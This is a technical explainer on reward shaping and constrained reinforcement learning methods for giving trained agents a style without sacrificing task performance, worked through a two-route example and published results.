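Under exact shaping, a fully trained agent can keep a style that the task reward already favours, such as the humanoid's straighter legs. It may also keep a style that doesn't lower the task return, if the learner happens to settle on it, or one that lowers the return too little for its network to learn the difference. Any other style depends on a limitation that the designer must preserve, for instance by ending training early or never letting the agent plan further ahead. The central route in the two-route example depends on such a limitation because it gives up a tenth of the return.

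Taking the central path also reduced the Microsoft agent's task reward. When the team required the agent to keep its full original task reward, it hardly moved away from the walls, so a tie between equally good paths is an unlikely explanation. Unfinished training, an imprecise network and a missing discount factor all remain possible, and neither Microsoft report shows which one produced the style. Longer training on an unchanged reward would help to tell them apart, because a style caused by unfinished training should fade, while one caused by a missing discount factor should stay until someone corrects the formula.

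## Can any style reward be given the same guarantee?

Potential-based shaping requires the designer to score states, but many styles, such as "turn smoothly" and "go right when possible", are about actions. A potential over states can reward an action only through the state it leads to. If a sharp turn and a gentle one leave the agent in the same doorway, facing the same way, shaping gives both the same reward. With a plain style reward, the designer can reward the action directly. Several researchers have therefore tried to extend the guarantee to rewards of any kind.

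### Potentials over actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so the designer can write Φ(s, a). They developed two versions. Look-ahead advice uses the agent's next action a′:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Look-back advice uses the previous state and action instead:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ

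The look-ahead version can discourage the action the designer wants to encourage. In the two-route example, suppose the designer gives the action "towards the centre" at Start a potential of 2 and every other action 0. An agent that goes towards the centre then receives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the designer could avoid this by also giving potentials to the actions that come next, but would then have to know where each action leads.

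The potentials still cancel along the path, but the remaining term, −Φ(s, a), now differs between actions in the same state. Going to the centre has a shaped value of 8.1 − 2 = 6.1, while the value of the wall route stays at 9.

The agent must therefore add the potential back by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). The centre is then worth 6.1 + 2 = 8.1 again, and the agent takes the wall route, as the guarantee requires. As with a potential over states, the advice affects the agent only until its values settle.

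Look-back advice rewards the wanted action immediately, then one step later subtracts that reward divided by the discount factor of 0.9. If the moves into Centre 1 and Centre 2 each have a potential of b, the shaping rewards along the central route are b, then b − b/0.9 = −0.11b, then −b/0.9 = −1.11b. After discounting, these sum to 0. The agent doesn't need to add anything back when it chooses an action, because the remainder depends on its previous action, which it can no longer change. Look-back advice is equivalent to an ordinary potential over states that include the last move. It can reward smooth turning, but it gives a fully trained agent no additional incentive to turn smoothly.

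### Learning the potential from the reward

A designer who wants to pay 1 for each smooth turn would rather not work out which potential produces that payment. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method, dynamic potential-based advice, that learns the potential during training. The designer supplies any reward as advice, and the agent learns a second table of values, Φ, from the advice with its sign reversed. After each step, the program moves Φ(s, a) a fraction of the way towards

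−advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

The agent then receives the look-ahead shaping reward for the current Φ. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) equals its target on average. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the designer's advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the agent wouldn't need to add anything back when choosing actions, provided Φ started at zero.

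These two claims can't both hold in general. If the shaping reward equals the advice, the agent is in effect training on the task reward plus a plain style reward, which can change the best policy. Suppose the advice in the two-route example is 0.7 for each move into a central state and for each wait. For an agent on the central route, Φ settles at −0.7 for the move into Centre 2 and −0.7 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −1.33 for the move into Centre 1. The shaped value of going to the centre is then 8.1 + 1.33 = 9.43, the same as with a plain style reward of 0.7. If the advice were 1.2 instead, the agent would wait forever.

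In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The proof adds up the shaping rewards from the first step of learning, which leaves −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. This term is zero for every action if Φ starts at zero. But when the agent chooses an action at a later time t, the sum from that point leaves −Φₜ(s, a). By then the learned values of Φ differ between actions, so this term favours some of them.

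The original experiments were unlikely to expose this because they tested only helpful advice. One task was the 20 × 20 grid where a plain reward for moving right or down had trapped the agent in a loop, and the other was balancing a pole on a cart. The method sped up learning in both, and Behboudian and colleagues replicated this result. The loop should eventually have become attractive on the grid as well, but Φ takes time to learn and 100 episodes may have been too few.

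Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid. The agent received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an advice reward of 1 for every move away from it. Next to the goal, the advice reward for stepping away therefore equaled the task reward for finishing, and the agent could come back and do it again. Over 50 runs, agents trained with dynamic potential-based advice did not converge to the shortest route. Raising the initial rate of random actions from 10 percent to 30 or 50 percent did not help.

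Adding the current potential Φₜ back each time the agent chooses an action fixes the guarantee. With this correction, agents learned the shortest route despite the bad advice. However, when the team reversed the advice to point towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

The reason is that the correction uses the latest potential, while the Q-values still reflect earlier ones. Because Φ learns from reversed advice, its values for the recommended actions become more negative as training goes on. Suppose the agent learned a shaped value of 8.6 for the centre when the potential was −0.5, and the potential has since fallen to −1.33. The agent computes 8.6 − 1.33 = 7.27, which is less than the true 8.1, so good advice makes the recommended action look worse than it is. Once the Q-values and potentials settle, the correction is exact and the advice has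 no effect on the choice.

### Adding the advice to the choice instead of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues proposed a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and keeps a separate table Φ, which here estimates the future return from the advice itself. It then takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a number the designer chooses, until it reaches zero. The agent then acts on the task values alone, so with enough further training it can recover from any bad advice.

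On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the shortest route when given bad advice and learned slightly faster than an unadvised agent when given good advice. It also learned faster on the larger grid and the cart-pole task, where the advice was again good. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C for each condition and reported the best. On the small grid, the best value was 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice. Setting C to 5 removes the advice's influence within a few episodes.

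Two members of the team, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), later acknowledged that this choice is harder for someone who doesn't know how good the advice is. Their paper, *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed schedule with a running comparison. In the simplest version, the agent randomly chooses to follow either the advice or its own task values for a whole episode. When the average return from the advice falls below the average from the task values, the agent permanently drops the advice.

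This is a sensible test for advice meant to help with the task, but a poor one for style. Even if the advice led the agent straight along the central route, its episodes would return 8.1, compared with 9 for the wall route. The agent would reject the style because it lowers the return, which the designer already knew and had accepted.

With PIES, the style is gone once ξ reaches zero. If the designer holds ξ constant instead, the style can stay, but the guarantee is lost. The useful range of ξ can also be narrow. For example, suppose the advice is +1 for each move into a central state and for each wait, Φ is the advice for the action itself, with no estimate of later advice, and the Q-values are correct for the task.

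| ξ | Start: wall | Start: centre | Centre 2: go on | Centre 2: wait | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 9 | Wall route |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8.6 | 10 | 9.5 | Wall route |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.05 | 10 | 9.95 | Central route |
| 1.2 | 9 | 9.3 | 10 | 10.2 | Waits forever |

The weight must lie between 0.9 and 1. Below that range the advice changes nothing, and above it the agent never finishes.

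The range is wider if Φ includes later advice, as it does in PIES. The move from Start towards the centre then has a Φ of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the useful weights run from about 0.47 to 1, the same range as for a plain style reward. When the agent learns both tables for the policy it is currently following, Q + ξΦ is its expected return under the task reward plus ξ times the advice. Holding ξ constant is therefore another way of adding a plain style reward with weight ξ, and the designer still has to search for a workable value.

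With the usual schedule, the agent takes the central route only while ξ passes through this range. If C is 50, ξ falls by 0.02 per episode. If both tables are already accurate, the agent takes the central route for 26 episodes and then goes back to the wall. A designer could keep the style by stopping the schedule at ξ = 0.7, but would then be relying on that weight rather than on the proof.

### Paying a bonus and taking it back

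Exploration research has a similar problem. Researchers often add intrinsic motivation, a bonus for things like visiting unfamiliar places, to help agents when rewards are rare. An agent may pursue the bonus instead of the task, and the bonus is hard to write as a potential because it can depend on everything the agent has done so far. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias (2024) note that lowering the bonus's weight may make it less useful and still doesn't generally guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

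Their alternative, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the bonuses the agent has received, adjusted for discounting. In the two-route example, a bonus of b for each arrival in a central state adds b to the reward on each of the first two steps. The last step then subtracts b/0.81 + b/0.9, or about 2.35b. Discounted to Start, that is 1.9b, which exactly cancels the bonuses. An agent that waited forever would keep its bonuses, so every episode must end, if necessary at a time limit. The bonus at each step must also not depend on what the agent does later. A reward for smooth turns meets this condition because it depends only on the current turn and the ones before it.

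Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the idea to subtracting each bonus at any later time, a method they called generalized reward matching (GRM). A designer could, for instance, subtract each bonus ten steps after giving it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With a delay of one step, the method is much the same as look-back advice. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM covers exactly the same rewards as potential-based shaping in its most general form, so no choice of delay can make a style optimal if the task reward doesn't already favour it.

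The delay does affect how long the agent takes to discover that the bonus is worthless. Forbes and colleagues tested this in DoorKey-8×8, the grid world with a key and a locked door, using a bonus that shrinks with each visit to the same place. An agent could collect a little extra reward by dawdling on the way to the goal. The table gives the results for the setting where dawdling added the most reward. In the last three rows, the program also subtracts the average bonus at each step.

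| Bonus | Training steps before reliable success | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 634.8 (the limit was 640) |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end (PBIM) | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps (GRM) | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step (GRM) | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

Dawdling here behaves like a style that somewhat reduces task performance. The agent with the plain bonus kept dawdling, while the agents whose bonus was cancelled within ten steps had mostly stopped. When the bonus was cancelled at the end of the episode, the agent still took about 13 more steps than those agents after 10 million steps of training, although dawdling wasn't optimal for it either. Forbes and colleagues deliberately delayed the cancellation so that the agent would keep treating the bonus as a hint. A designer could use the same delay to make a style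 last longer during training, but further training should still remove it.

Taking back a bonus late becomes unmanageable in long episodes. With γ = 0.9, taking back a bonus of 1 after 100 steps requires a penalty of 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or nearly 38,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards and long episodes. The PBIM agents never scored because the final penalty grew so large that it stopped them from learning. GRM worked best with a delay of one step but still scored below the plain exploration bonus.

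They also tried a version of PIES that reduced the weight of the bonus to zero halfway through training. Those agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the weight approached zero, and never recovered. The game was apparently too hard for them to maintain the performance they had already reached, even though an agent that no longer receives a bonus is in principle free to learn the best policy for the task.

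### Correcting only the rewards that change the best action

The methods so far protect the task by making the added rewards cancel or by removing them. The guarantee only requires that the best actions stay best, so an added reward can still favour some actions over others. Forbes and colleagues' action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) estimates the future task reward and the future bonus separately, and changes the bonus only where it would alter which actions are best.

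In the ideal version, which assumes perfect estimates, the correction follows two rules:

- If an action is worse than the best one for the task, the method lowers its bonus until the action is still worse in total, by at least a tiny margin ε.
- If an action is among the best for the task, the method raises its bonus, where necessary, until its total equals that of the other best actions.

Consider a plain style reward of b = 0.7 in the two-route example. Without ADOPS, the central route would return 9.43 and beat the wall route's 9. ADOPS subtracts just over 0.43 from the reward for entering Centre 1, which lowers the central route's return to 9 − ε. At b = 0.3, the central route returns only 8.67, so ADOPS changes nothing. At b = 1.2, ADOPS also keeps the value of waiting in Centre 2 just under the 10 the agent gets for going on, so the agent doesn't wait forever.

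Forbes and colleagues proved that some of these rewards can't be written as potential-based shaping. The theorem that only the potential-based form is safe in every environment still holds, because ADOPS uses information about the particular task to decide what to correct. A practical version replaces the ideal values with the learned values of the agent's current policy. Its proof assumes that those values are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve.

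The practical version did better in *Montezuma's Revenge* than PBIM, GRM or PIES. A variant that phased in the correction during training also beat the plain bonus (20 runs each, p = 0.038). The main advantage over PIES seems to have been that the agents could keep receiving the bonus throughout training.

ADOPS brings the agent as close to choosing the central route as the guarantee allows. With potential-based shaping, the central route stays 0.9 behind the other route. With ADOPS it is behind by only ε, which may be too small for a neural network to detect. The agent might then take either route, but nothing in the method makes it prefer the one the designer wants.

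The second rule also prevents the designer from using style to choose between policies that do the task equally well. Suppose both routes returned 9, and the designer added a small reward b for entering the centre. A plain style reward would break the tie in favour of the central route. ADOPS would also add b to the return of the route that scrapes along the wall, because it guarantees that every policy that was optimal for the task stays optimal.

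## How can a designer trade a fixed amount of task performance for style?

The central route returns 8.1 and the wall route returns 9, so taking the central route lowers the agent's task return by 0.9. A method that preserves the task's optimal policy can't make a fully trained agent take the central route. A designer who still wants that route has to decide how much task performance to give up for it.

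Potential-based shaping can't reduce the amount of task performance an agent must give up for a given amount of style. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that shaping leaves the Pareto front unchanged when an agent has several rewards. The Pareto front is the set of best available trade-offs, where one reward can rise only if another falls. The designer can still choose a point on the front, and several methods let them choose it without searching for a reward weight by hand.

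### A minimum task reward

A ratio of four parts style reward to one part task reward means little to a game designer. A task reward can be easier to interpret. If an agent loses 1 point per second, a return of −15 means that it took 15 seconds to reach the goal. Microsoft Research therefore had the designer set the lowest acceptable task return, and wrote a scheduler, a program that adjusts the style weight during training:

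style weight = maximum weight × (current task return − minimum) / (starting task return − minimum)

Training starts with the style reward at its maximum weight. As the agent moves away from the walls, its task return falls and the weight shrinks. When the return falls to the minimum, the weight is zero and the agent trains on the task reward alone. If the return recovers, the weight rises again.

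The team tried five minimum task returns, from 150 down to 110, with an agent whose task return started at 150. In each run the task return ended near the minimum, and the agent kept further from the walls when the minimum was lower. With a minimum of 150, the agent could not give up any task return, so it hardly moved away from the walls.

Microsoft Research doesn't say whether these runs used potential-based shaping. The scheduler works by letting the agent give up task return, which exact potential-based shaping would prevent once training was complete.

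The scheduler may not produce the style every time. In the two-route example, suppose the maximum weight is 0.9 and the minimum return is 8. When the agent takes the wall route, the weight is 0.9, which makes the central route better. If the agent switches completely, its return falls to 8.1, the weight drops to 0.09 and the wall route is better again. An agent that changes its policy gradually would settle at a weight of about 0.47, where the routes are equally good, and take the central one in about 53 percent of episodes. This is less of a problem in a real room, where the agent can move slightly further from the wall instead of choosing between two fixed routes.

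### Letting training find the weight

The scheduler is a rule of thumb for a standard problem in constrained optimisation:

maximise the style return, subject to task return ≥ c

The number c is the floor. The usual solution introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and trains the agent to maximise

style return + λ × (task return − c)

After each batch of episodes, the program raises λ, the weight on the task reward, if the task return is below the floor and lowers it if the return is above. For any fixed positive λ, the best policy is the same as for the task reward plus 1/λ times the style reward. The agent therefore still trains on a weighted sum, but the program searches for the weight within a single training run.

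*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki et al., 2019) used this method to make simulated robots move with less force. A humanoid had to earn an average reward of at least 0.9 per step, out of a maximum of 1. While standing, it earned about the same reward as a humanoid trained with the benchmark's usual fixed bonus for gentle control, and its force penalty was 80 percent lower. The method gave no incentive to exceed the minimum reward, so while walking, the humanoid slowed down to save force until its reward was close to this minimum (0.903 in the second half of the episode, against 0.990 with the fixed bonus).

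A single multiplier can also overshoot. A simulated four-legged robot required to move at 0.5 metres per second or faster swung between moving too slowly and using too much power. Bohez and colleagues reduced the swings by training a network to choose a separate multiplier for each state.

A designer may not know what return is possible, which makes it hard to choose a floor. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) set the floor at a fraction α of the best task return. They estimate that return by first training the agent on the task alone, then add the style reward and raise the estimate whenever the agent exceeds it.

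One experiment varied α for a robot arm that had to reach a target, with wavy movements as the recorded style. At α = 1 the arm ignored the recordings, at 0.9 it picked up some of the style, and at 0.8 it copied them fully while still meeting the floor on task performance. In five other tasks, simulated robots had to walk at requested speeds. Three of these required walking sideways, on stairs or on stepping stones, although the recordings showed mainly forward movement on flat ground. When the style weight was fixed at half the total, a humanoid failed on stairs and stepping stones. With the automatic weight, it performed about as well as one trained without any style, and it imitated the recordings better.

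The team also tested a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, over eight rounds at 2 metres per second. It used 14.5 percent less mechanical energy than a robot trained on the task alone, and kept its feet in the air longer at each step (0.37 seconds against 0.28). The change in gait is clearer than the energy saving, because the energy measurements varied by about 500 joules while the averages differed by only 194.

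Setting the floor as a fraction α of the agent's best return makes sense only when returns are positive. If the agent loses a point per second and its best return is −15, then α = 0.9 gives a floor of −13.5, which requires the agent to finish faster than its best time. For a task like this, the designer should set the floor in seconds instead.

### Limits on how often a behaviour occurs

The same mathematics also works in reverse, where the designer requires a certain amount of style and the agent maximises task return within that requirement. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) developed this approach at the game company Ubisoft in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The designer writes a yes-or-no test for each behaviour and limits how often the behaviour may occur. For example, an agent may stand in lava for at most 1 percent of its time steps. Each limit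 has its own multiplier. A percentage is easier for the designer to choose than a weight.

Roy and colleagues first measured how hard it is to find fixed weights. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time and keeping enough energy 99 percent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each behaviour and trained an agent on every combination. When the marker was the only requirement, all seven agents met it and several also did the task well. When the lava requirement was added, only two of 49 agents met both requirements and did the task well, and with all three requirements, none of the 343 agents did.

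The automatic weights worked when each limit was imposed alone. With all five limits, the agent learned to satisfy them but failed the task entirely, because nearly every attempt to move towards the goal broke a limit. Roy and colleagues fixed this by requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99 percent of episodes. It then met all five limits and completed the task. It learned faster when the multiplier for this requirement also raised the weight of the ordinary task reward, which gives feedback at every step.

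They also had to stop the multipliers from growing indefinitely. In one test they gave the agent an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew so large in the meantime that the agent's performance collapsed. Forcing all the weights to sum to 1 prevented the collapse. The full method also worked on a much larger map with buildings, uneven ground and four limits, although training took up to 50 million steps.

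An agent can satisfy every limit in a way the designer never considered. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Max Brodeur describes applying the method to game vehicles during an internship at Ubisoft. The cars had to stay close to a path and drive at a target speed. After a few hours of training, they turned around and drove away from the destination at the right speed. This met both requirements because the path requirement measured only sideways distance. Brodeur added a requirement for progress along the path, and after about 20 hours of training the cars drove properly.

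### What a floor of 8 allows

In the two-route example, suppose the designer requires a task return of at least 8 and again gives a style reward of 1 each time the agent arrives in a central state.

| Behaviour | Task return | Style return | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall route | 9 | 0 | Yes |
| Central route | 8.1 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Central route with one wait | 7.29 | 2.71 | No |
| Waiting forever | 0 | 10 | No |

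The central route has the most style of the behaviours that meet the floor, but the designer may still not get exactly what they wanted, because the floor applies to the average over all episodes and the central route is 0.1 above it. An agent that varies its behaviour between episodes can use up that 0.1 by waiting one extra step in about 12 percent of episodes, since 8.1 − 0.123 × 0.81 = 8. It can also use it up by never arriving in about 1.2 percent of episodes and taking the central route in the rest, since 0.988 × 8.1 = 8.

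Both versions raise the average style return from 1.9 to 2, so the agent chooses either of them over the plain central route. As Roy and colleagues note, the best policy under a constraint may have to act at random. The method does not favour harmless short waits over rare complete failures. In this example, each unit of style gained by waiting lowers task return by exactly one unit, however the agent spreads the waiting.

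The floor can be too high. At 8.5, the agent takes the central route in only 56 percent of episodes and scrapes along the wall in the rest. Only a floor of exactly 8.1 makes it take the central route every time without waiting. Setting α = 0.9 happens to give that floor here, but a designer wouldn't know this in a real game.

Bohez and colleagues recognised that an agent can meet a requirement on average and still break it at particular moments. Their separate multipliers let them set a floor in every state. Each floor still applies to an average over what may happen next, so a floor of 8 everywhere would permit some waiting. Stricter floors for later states would prevent it. For example, if the return from Centre 2 had to be 10, any wait there would break the requirement. But to set such floors, the designer must know what return is possible from each state.

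A separate success requirement is simpler. Roy and colleagues required the agent to arrive in 99 percent of episodes. This would rule out a 1.2 percent failure rate, but it would still allow failures in 1 percent of episodes and short waits in many more.

A floor can also help a designer who is choosing between clips. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) describes a search for a set of policies that differ as much as possible while each earns at least α times the best return. In the two-route example, both routes qualify when α = 0.9. The designer could then see a clip of the central route, which the original agent would never take.

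### Putting the task strictly first

A designer who doesn't want to give up any task return can use a lexicographic ordering, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that find the policies with the highest task return and choose the one among them with the highest style return. Unlike a constraint with a fixed floor, this doesn't require the designer to know what task return is possible.

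Under a strict ordering, the agent in the two-route example takes the wall route because the central route is worse for the task. If both routes returned 9, it would take the central one and keep doing so. Exact shaping can't break such a tie, so a strict ordering gives the designer more style without lowering the task return. This can go wrong if the task reward doesn't penalise delay. With γ = 1 for the task and no time limit, an agent could wait a thousand steps in Centre 2 before going to Goal, and the wait would rank as an improvement.

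Skalse and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to the right policy under certain conditions. Their version of Q-learning treats actions as tied if their task values differ by no more than a tolerance τ, to allow for small estimation errors. The proof requires τ to be smaller than any real difference between action values, which a designer usually can't check beforehand.

A larger tolerance τ for each action makes more room for style, but the agent can use it at every step, so it is much riskier than a floor on the return of the whole episode. In the two-route example, a τ of 0.9 lets the agent choose the centre at Start. At τ = 1, waiting in Centre 2 also counts as tied with going on, because a single wait lowers the return by only 1. The agent then makes the same choice at every step and waits forever. Skalse and colleagues give a general bound on the loss of τ/(1 − γ), which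 is 10 here and more than the whole task return.

In a related method, the agent pursues the first reward only until it reaches a threshold, then turns to the next. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier algorithms of this kind lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes and a new algorithm that could address both problems.

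### Priorities inside a potential

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, combine priorities with potential-based shaping. The designer sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a car on a track, safety means not hitting the walls, the target is to complete a lap, and comfort includes gentle steering and keeping to the centre. Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in every state, and the potential is

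Φ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × (sum of the comfort scores)

If the car violates the safety requirement, everything is multiplied by 0. Halfway round the track, where the target score is about 0.5, comfort counts about half as much as it does near the end. The agent's reward at each step is the change in potential, plus 1 if it reaches the target.

Berducci and colleagues trained 10 agents for each of eight simulated tasks and tested each agent in 50 episodes. They compared their method with the expert-written reward for each environment and with a sum that gave every requirement the same weight. In the table, the comfort score is the rate of safe completion, with each episode weighted by how well it met the comfort requirements.

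| Task | Safe completion: HPRS | Safe completion: expert reward | Safe completion: equal weights | Comfort score: HPRS | Comfort score: expert reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with obstacle | 87% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 75% |
| Lunar lander with obstacle | 91% | 72% | 91% | 89% | 72% |
| Two-legged walker | 96% | 99% | 40% | 48% | 51% |
| Walker on rough ground | 85% | 29% | 3% | 44% | 17% |
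| Driving a lap | 73% | 74% | 69% | 33% | 20% |
| Following another car | 99% | 97% | 73% | 46% | 34% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 90% | 96% | 73% | 44% | 23% |
| Humanoid | 74% | 99% | 0% | 28% | 23% |

HPRS had a higher comfort score than the expert reward in seven of the eight tasks, although the humanoid completed its task much less often with HPRS. Equal weights worked well for the cart-pole and lander but did poorly on several harder tasks. HPRS is most useful where nobody has yet written a good reward, because it did reasonably well on every task without tuning weights.

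The team also trained agents without the comfort requirements. Adding the requirements raised the share of time with smooth control from 32 to 70 percent and with gentle steering from 8 to 27 percent, but it lowered the share of time the car stayed above its minimum speed from 89 to 48 percent. The requirements conflicted with one another, and the method does not rank requirements within the comfort group.

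In theory, the shaping in HPRS shouldn't change the best policy. Berducci and colleagues prove this policy invariance for γ = 1, but they trained their cart-pole, lander and walker agents with γ = 0.99. The mismatch adds an ordinary reward of one hundredth of the potential at every step, as omitting the discount factor did in the Microsoft formula. The proof also doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. The experiments don't show whether the extra comfort comes from these gaps or from the way shaping guides unfinished training. A designer can use HPRS to encourage comfort but can't use it to get a known amount.

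### What each method promises

| Method | Promise if training succeeds | What the designer must measure | What an agent can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shaping | The task's best policy stays best, with no promise of style | The potential of each state | Flaws in the task reward |
| Floor on task return | The most style for that average return | Task return, and the best possible return if the floor is a fraction | Any slack above the floor, including through rare failures |
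| Limits on behaviours | The best task return within the limits | How often each behaviour occurs | Anything the limits don't cover |
| Strict priority | The most style among the task's best policies | Separate values for task and style | Delays that cost no task return |
| HPRS | The same as exact shaping, if its conditions hold | A score for each requirement in each state | Flaws in the target reward, and rewards left over from inexact shaping |

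Microsoft's scheduler is designed to keep task return above a floor, but there is no proof that it finds the most style possible. For an agent that scrapes along walls, a performance floor measured in seconds combined with a required success rate is probably the most practical choice, because a designer can understand both numbers and measure them in the finished agent. Measuring the success rate takes many episodes. If an agent fails to arrive in 1.2 percent of episodes, a test of 100 episodes has a 29 percent chance of showing no failures, and it takes about 250 episodes to bring that chance below 5 percent.

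## Can the style be changed while the trained agent stays frozen?

Floors, limits and priorities all work through further training, and most of them need the task reward. A designer may have neither the time for one nor the code for the other. In 2023, Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Residual Q-Learning*, gave this situation a name, policy customization. The designer has a trained policy and a style reward, and wants the best policy for

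total reward = ω × task reward + style reward

without knowing the task reward. The weight ω sets how much the task counts. This is the familiar weighted sum with a plain style reward, except that one of its two terms is missing.

### Replacing the task reward with the agent's probabilities

The trained agent's action probabilities can stand in for the missing term. For an entropy-regularised agent, let α be the weight on its bonus for varied choices (it equals 1/β in the earlier formula for such an agent's action probabilities). Taking logarithms of that formula gives

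α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state to the agent, including its future bonuses for variety. Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, we can also write

α log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with the agent's value function V as the potential. This kind of shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged for entropy-regularised agents. So the best policy for α log π plus the style reward is also best for the task reward plus the style reward, and the designer doesn't need to know the task reward.

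In the two-route example, suppose the frozen agent has α = 0.2. Its probabilities come out as follows:

| State | Action | Probability | α log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | towards the wall | 98.9% | 0.00 |
| Start | towards the centre | 1.1% | −0.90 |
| Centre 2 | go on | 99.3% | 0.00 |
| Centre 2 | wait | 0.7% | −1.00 |

The reward of 10 for reaching Goal has disappeared, but every departure from the best behaviour still lowers the task return. Going to the centre lowers it by 0.9, and waiting once lowers it by 1. If we add a style reward of b for each arrival in a central state, the wall route returns 0, the central route returns −0.9 + 1.9b and waiting forever returns −9 + 10b. Each of these is 9 less than the return with the real task reward, so the differences between them are the same.

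The range of useful weights is therefore also the same, from about 0.47 to 1. The theorem justifies replacing the task reward, but the designer still adds the style reward in its plain form, so the style reward can still interfere with the task.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the identity while studying how to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. They showed that any function of the state could replace V, so a policy alone can't determine the reward, and they related this freedom to Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, used the value function of a solved task as the potential for learning a new one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*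 (2025) uses α log π as its reference reward and adds a shaping term to it to get every other reward that produces the same policy. Li and colleagues derive their method from Bellman's equation for entropy-regularised agents, but it amounts to the same substitution.

A real agent may not meet the identity's conditions. An agent that never takes the central route gives it a probability of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no style reward could make up for it. The designer also usually doesn't know α. Li and colleagues treat the product of ω and α as a single number to tune. If a designer in the two-route example used log π alone, every penalty would be five times as large, and the useful values of b would run from about 2.4 to 5.

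The probabilities are also specific to one environment and one discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent's optimal behaviour under two different discount factors would determine its reward up to a constant, but a designer with one frozen agent has only one policy to observe. The designer would need the original reward to change the style and the discount factor at the same time.

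### Learning only the difference

Residual Q-learning trains a second set of values next to the frozen agent. The residual value, Q_R, is the Q-value for task and style together minus the Q-value for the task alone. With ω = 1 and the same α for both agents, it obeys

Q_R(s, a) = style reward + γ · expected value of α log (sum over a′ of π(a′ | s′) · exp(Q_R(s′, a′)/α))

Everything on the right is either the style reward, the frozen policy's probabilities or Q_R itself, so a program can learn Q_R by trial and error in the usual way. The customized agent then picks actions in proportion to

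π(a | s) · exp(Q_R(s, a)/α)

Adamczyk and colleagues had proved the same equation a year earlier, for an agent that has solved one task and receives a new reward.

With b = 0.7 in the two-route example, Q_R for going to the centre is 1.37. The exponential term then multiplies the odds of choosing the centre over the wall by about 940, so the customized agent takes the central route 91 percent of the time, up from 1.1 percent. It also waits on 22 percent of its turns in Centre 2, up from 0.7 percent, because the style reward now offsets most of the loss from waiting. A designer who wanted the agent to cross the centre quickly would need a less random agent or a different style reward.

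Learning Q-values for the style reward alone and combining them with the frozen agent's probabilities would be simpler, but it goes wrong because those values are calculated as if the agent will pursue only the style from then on. At Start, they give the centre a value of 10b, the return from waiting there forever, instead of the 1.9b the agent would collect on its way to Goal. In Centre 2, they also give waiting a value of 10b, which outweighs its penalty of 1 once b passes 0.1. The central route would then be best only for b between 0.09 and 0.1 (ignoring the bonuses for variety). Residual values avoid this because the frozen policy is part of their equation, so they reflect what the agent will do about the task later.

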